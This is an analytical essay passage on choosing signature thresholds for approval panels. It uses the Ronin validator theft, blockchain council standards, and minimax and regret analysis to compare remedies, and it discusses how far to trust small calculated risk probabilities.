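In March 2022 hackers stole 173,600 ether and $25.5 million in a dollar-linked currency from Ronin, a network built for the online game *Axie Infinity*. Withdrawals needed signatures from five of nine validators, the computers that approve transactions. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the company Sky Mavis controlled four of them, and the hackers gained access to all four after compromising one employee.

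The fifth signature came from a validator belonging to a separate organisation, which in November 2021 had let Sky Mavis sign some transactions on its behalf to cope with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, so the block had five members when an official list would have shown four. Sky Mavis took six days to notice the theft.

Fortune (2022) reported that the company would raise the threshold to eight of nine and add validators. A threshold of six would have stopped this theft, but a threshold of eight would also protect against two more validators being secretly compromised. However, it would block all withdrawals whenever any two of the nine validators were unavailable.

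Ethereum's developers have since adopted ways of checking for blocks of signers. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* counts all signers from one entity as a single signer and restates the threshold as the smallest number of entities that can meet it. By this count, the seven officials are four entities, and the one with four officials can meet a 4-of-7 rule alone. A 5-of-7 rule needs at least two entities, a 6-of-7 rule needs at least three, and a 7-of-7 rule needs all four.

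*The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (Buterin, 2025) describes a standard for the councils that can override such networks' automatic checks. At least six of a council's eight members must agree, and at least three of the eight must come from outside the main organisation. That organisation therefore has at most five seats, one short of the threshold. Base, a network with such a council, lists the same requirements. The standard stops the main organisation from acting alone but does not stop it from blocking the council, since any three members can do that.

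### Comparing the remedies

The government could raise the threshold, but it could also change who sits on the panel or how it counts their signatures. The table uses the starting values and R = 1,000:

| Arrangement | W | B | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-7, no other change | 0.0017 | 0.026 | 1.77 |
| 6-of-7, no other change | 0.00005 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 5-of-7, one seat moved out of the block | 0.0001 | 0.026 | 0.13 |
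| Any four signatures, at least two from outsiders | 0.00007 | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| 7-of-9, two outsiders added | 0.000005 | 0.053 | 0.058 |
| 5-of-7, alternates who can sign at any time | 0.0034 | 0.00003 | 3.35 |
| 6-of-7, alternates who can sign at any time | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 0.20 |
| 6-of-7, alternates who can sign only for an absent signer | 0.00005 | 0.002 | 0.055 |

Moving one seat lets someone independent of the leader, such as a court or the opposition, appoint one of the four. The leader can then capture only three signers and needs two of the four outsiders to meet a 5-of-7 rule. This makes a wrongful authorization 17 times less likely. B stays the same because the panel still has seven members, each available 90% of the time. Three people may be easier to capture than four, but even if c doubled to 0.04, W would be only 0.0002.

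If the government lacks the power to move a seat, it could instead require any four signatures, including at least two from outsiders. A captured block would still need two corrupted outsiders, as it does under 6-of-7, but the rule stops only a fifth as many legitimate commands. A plain threshold cannot do this because it treats all signatures alike. *Optimal Design of Systems Subject to Two Types of Error* gives conditions under which a plain threshold is best, and a panel with a known block does not meet them. The outsider rule's weaknesses are that the government must know who belongs to the block and that any two of the three outsiders can stop a command by refusing to sign.

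Adding signers helps only if the leader does not choose them and the threshold rises too. With two more outsiders, W under 5-of-9 is 0.0028, higher than under 5-of-7, because the leader can try five outsiders instead of three. A 7-of-9 rule is better than 6-of-7 on both W and B. It requires one more signature for two more signers, which fits Sah's proof that, with independent signers, the unrounded formula for the best threshold rises by less than one for each signer added. If the leader appoints both new signers, the block has six members, and W under 7-of-9 is 0.0017 again.

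Alternates are deputies who can sign in place of a panel member. If each alternate is unavailable 10% of the time, independently of the panel member, a seat is empty 1% of the time. But if both people can sign at any time, plotters have two chances to corrupt each seat, and its corruption probability outside the block rises from 3% to 5.9%. Under 5-of-7, B falls almost to zero and W doubles. At R = 1,000, the government would do better to use the extra availability to require all seven signatures, which reduces the expected loss to 0.072.

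Activating an alternate's key only when the panel member is absent would be safer. Each seat then has one working key at a time, so W stays at its original level. This arrangement depends on an honest and prompt record of absences, which the US Defense Department did not have when Austin was in hospital. Plotters could also remove a loyal signer to reach a weaker alternate.

The choice of alternates matters as much as the choice of signers. If the leader names an alternate for every outsider and those alternates can sign at any time, anyone who captures the leader's appointees controls all seven seats. W is then at least 0.02 at every threshold, and the outsiders provide no protection, however carefully the government chose them.

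These figures all leave out the bypass probability, e, which adds about R × e to each expected loss. If e is 0.0001, this adds about 0.1, which is more than the difference between several of the remedies.

### Which input matters most

A government would not know any of these inputs exactly. *Reliability models of m-out-of-n systems under incomplete information* (2004) notes that most methods assume exact probabilities and independent parts, and that these assumptions may be unreasonable for systems of people and machines. It proposes models that need only partial information, such as intervals.

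A simple way to use ranges is to vary one input at a time while keeping the others at their starting values. The last row varies the size of the block instead of a probability:

| Input | Range | W under 6-of-7 | Expected loss under 6-of-7 | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0.005 to 0.05 | 0.00001 to 0.00013 | 0.16 to 0.28 | 6-of-7 throughout |
| a₀ | 0.01 to 0.06 | 0.000006 to 0.0002 | 0.16 to 0.36 | 6-of-7 throughout |
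| u | 0.05 to 0.20 | No change | 0.10 to 0.48 | 6-of-7 throughout |
| R | 100 to 10,000 | No change | 0.15 to 0.68 | 6-of-7, then 7-of-7 |
| Size of the block | 3 to 5 | 0.000002 to 0.0012 | 0.15 to 1.33 | 5-of-7, 6-of-7, then 7-of-7 |

The size of the block matters most. Each additional member raises the best threshold by one, and a fifth member makes a wrongful authorization under 6-of-7 more than 20 times as likely. With five members in the block, 6-of-7 is worse than forbidding the command, which has an expected loss of 1. The block at Ronin was also one member larger than it appeared, because its fifth member was hidden.

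The capture probability, c, would probably be the hardest input to estimate and the one officials argued about most, but 6-of-7 remains the best rule across the whole range of c when the other inputs stay fixed. The government would learn more by finding out who appointed, pays or can dismiss each signer, and by running drills to measure u, which changes the expected loss more than c or a₀ does.

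The outsiders' honesty also matters more as the threshold rises. Under 4-of-7, W is roughly c whatever the outsiders do. Under 5-of-7 it is roughly c × 3a₀, because the leader needs one outsider, and under 6-of-7 it is roughly c × 3a₀², because the leader needs two. Halving a₀ therefore halves W under 5-of-7 but cuts it to a quarter under 6-of-7.

### The threshold that does least badly

Varying one input at a time misses cases in which several estimates are wrong together. *Minimax design of two-state k-out-of-n systems* (Kouikoglou and Phillis, 1993) covers such cases by choosing a threshold for the worst case. It allows for uncertainty in the probabilities that the system's parts succeed or fail, and in the probability that the system is in each of its two states.

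Under the minimax approach, the government finds the greatest loss each threshold could produce anywhere in the ranges, then picks the threshold whose greatest loss is smallest. Kouikoglou and Phillis look for a saddle point, a combination of threshold and inputs at which the designer cannot lower the loss by changing the threshold and an opponent cannot raise it by changing the inputs. In one example, they found the resulting design robust to uncertainty.

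With R fixed at 1,000 and a block of four, the saddle point is easy to find. A higher c, a₀ or u never lowers the loss, so the worst case for every threshold has all three at the top of their ranges. The best threshold for that case is the minimax choice:

| Rule | Loss at the starting values | Greatest loss | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-of-7 | 20.0 | 50.4 | 50.1 |
| 5-of-7 | 1.77 | 8.6 | 8.2 |
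| 6-of-7 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| 7-of-7 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Forbid the command | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

Minimax selects 7-of-7 because its greatest loss, 0.80, is the smallest of any threshold's. This is a very cautious choice, since 7-of-7 has more than twice the expected loss of 6-of-7 at the starting values and does only slightly better if every estimate is at its worst.

The last column shows each rule's maximum regret, which is a less pessimistic test. Regret is a rule's loss minus the loss of the best rule for the true inputs. The 6-of-7 rule has the lowest maximum regret, at 0.25. This occurs when signers are as corruptible as the ranges allow but rarely absent, so 7-of-7 would have been better. When signers are honest but often absent, 5-of-7 would have been better, and the regret for 6-of-7 is 0.13.

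Bergemann, Gan and Li (2023), in *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, find a similar balance for a decision-maker who relies on an expert with unknown preferences. With two possible actions, the rule that minimizes the maximum regret makes the worst errors in the two directions equal. An approval threshold must be a whole number, so it can balance the two errors only roughly.

The regret test still selects 6-of-7 if R is fixed at any value between about 40 and 1,370, and selects 7-of-7 at higher values. Its weakness is that it depends on the ends of the ranges, however unlikely they are. The test would select 7-of-7 if the upper limit for a₀ were 0.09 instead of 0.06, or if the government could not rule out a fifth member of the block.

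Adding two outsiders to the panel helps more than either test. A 7-of-9 rule then has a greatest loss of 0.36, less than half that of the best seven-signer rule in the table.

### Whether the numbers mean anything

One objection is that these calculations make guesses look more precise than they are. Nobody knows whether c is 0.02 or 0.2, and multiplying it by another guess does not make it more reliable.

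*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers a similar objection about the risks of advanced AI by arguing that risk management can't avoid rough and contested probabilities, and that doing nothing is also a choice. A government that refuses to estimate c still has to choose a threshold, and a 4-of-7 rule is reasonable only if the leader is very unlikely to capture the block or if a wrongful authorization would do little harm. This argument justifies doing the calculation, but it doesn't justify trusting every result.

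The smallest numbers deserve the least trust. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If A means that the argument is sound and X is the catastrophe, then:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is flawed, the overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw may even be too low, since they cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals.

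The same formula applies to the 6-of-7 rule. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the block model omits something important, such as a second leader with a hold over the outsiders, and that W is 0.05 in that case. The overall chance of a wrongful authorization is 0.00055, ten times the calculated figure. Under 5-of-7, the overall chance is 0.0022, only about a quarter above that rule's calculated figure. The higher threshold is still safer, but by a factor of 4 instead of 33.

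Ord and colleagues argue that when a calculated probability is extremely low, doubt about the argument behind it pushes the estimate up, because almost any other value is higher. This holds even though the model could also be too pessimistic. They recommend checking the result with a second, independent argument, because two arguments are less likely to both be flawed than either one is alone. Experts' direct estimates for the whole panel could serve as that second argument, provided the experts had not seen the model.

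Nuclear regulators similarly distinguished between comparing designs and stating an overall risk. In 1975 a government study estimated that someone living near a nuclear plant had a one-in-five-billion chance each year of dying in a reactor accident. A review group later found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, partly because nobody could quantify common-cause failures. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. It still let its staff use the study's probabilities to compare designs, provided they took the criticisms into account. It also supported wider use of the study's method where the data were adequate.

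Deliberate attacks make an overall figure even harder to defend. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) concludes that rare events and adaptive adversaries make the total risk of nuclear war difficult to assess, but that risk analysis is still valuable for clarifying assumptions, comparing options and deciding what further evidence to collect. The study's second report, published under the same title in 2024, adds that a reliable analysis must in principle describe every way the bad outcome could happen. No government could be sure it had listed every way to capture its signers.

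Some conclusions from the seven-signer decision hold across the ranges. Under 4-of-7, W cannot fall below c, however honest the outsiders are. Under 5-of-7, W could be anywhere from 0.00015 to 0.0085, but moving one seat out of the block always divides it by at least 7. These conclusions depend only on the list of block members being correct and the outsiders being independent of the leader. A minister could use them to argue for moving the seat, but could not honestly tell parliament that a 6-of-7 rule has a one-in-19,000 chance of letting an illegitimate command through.
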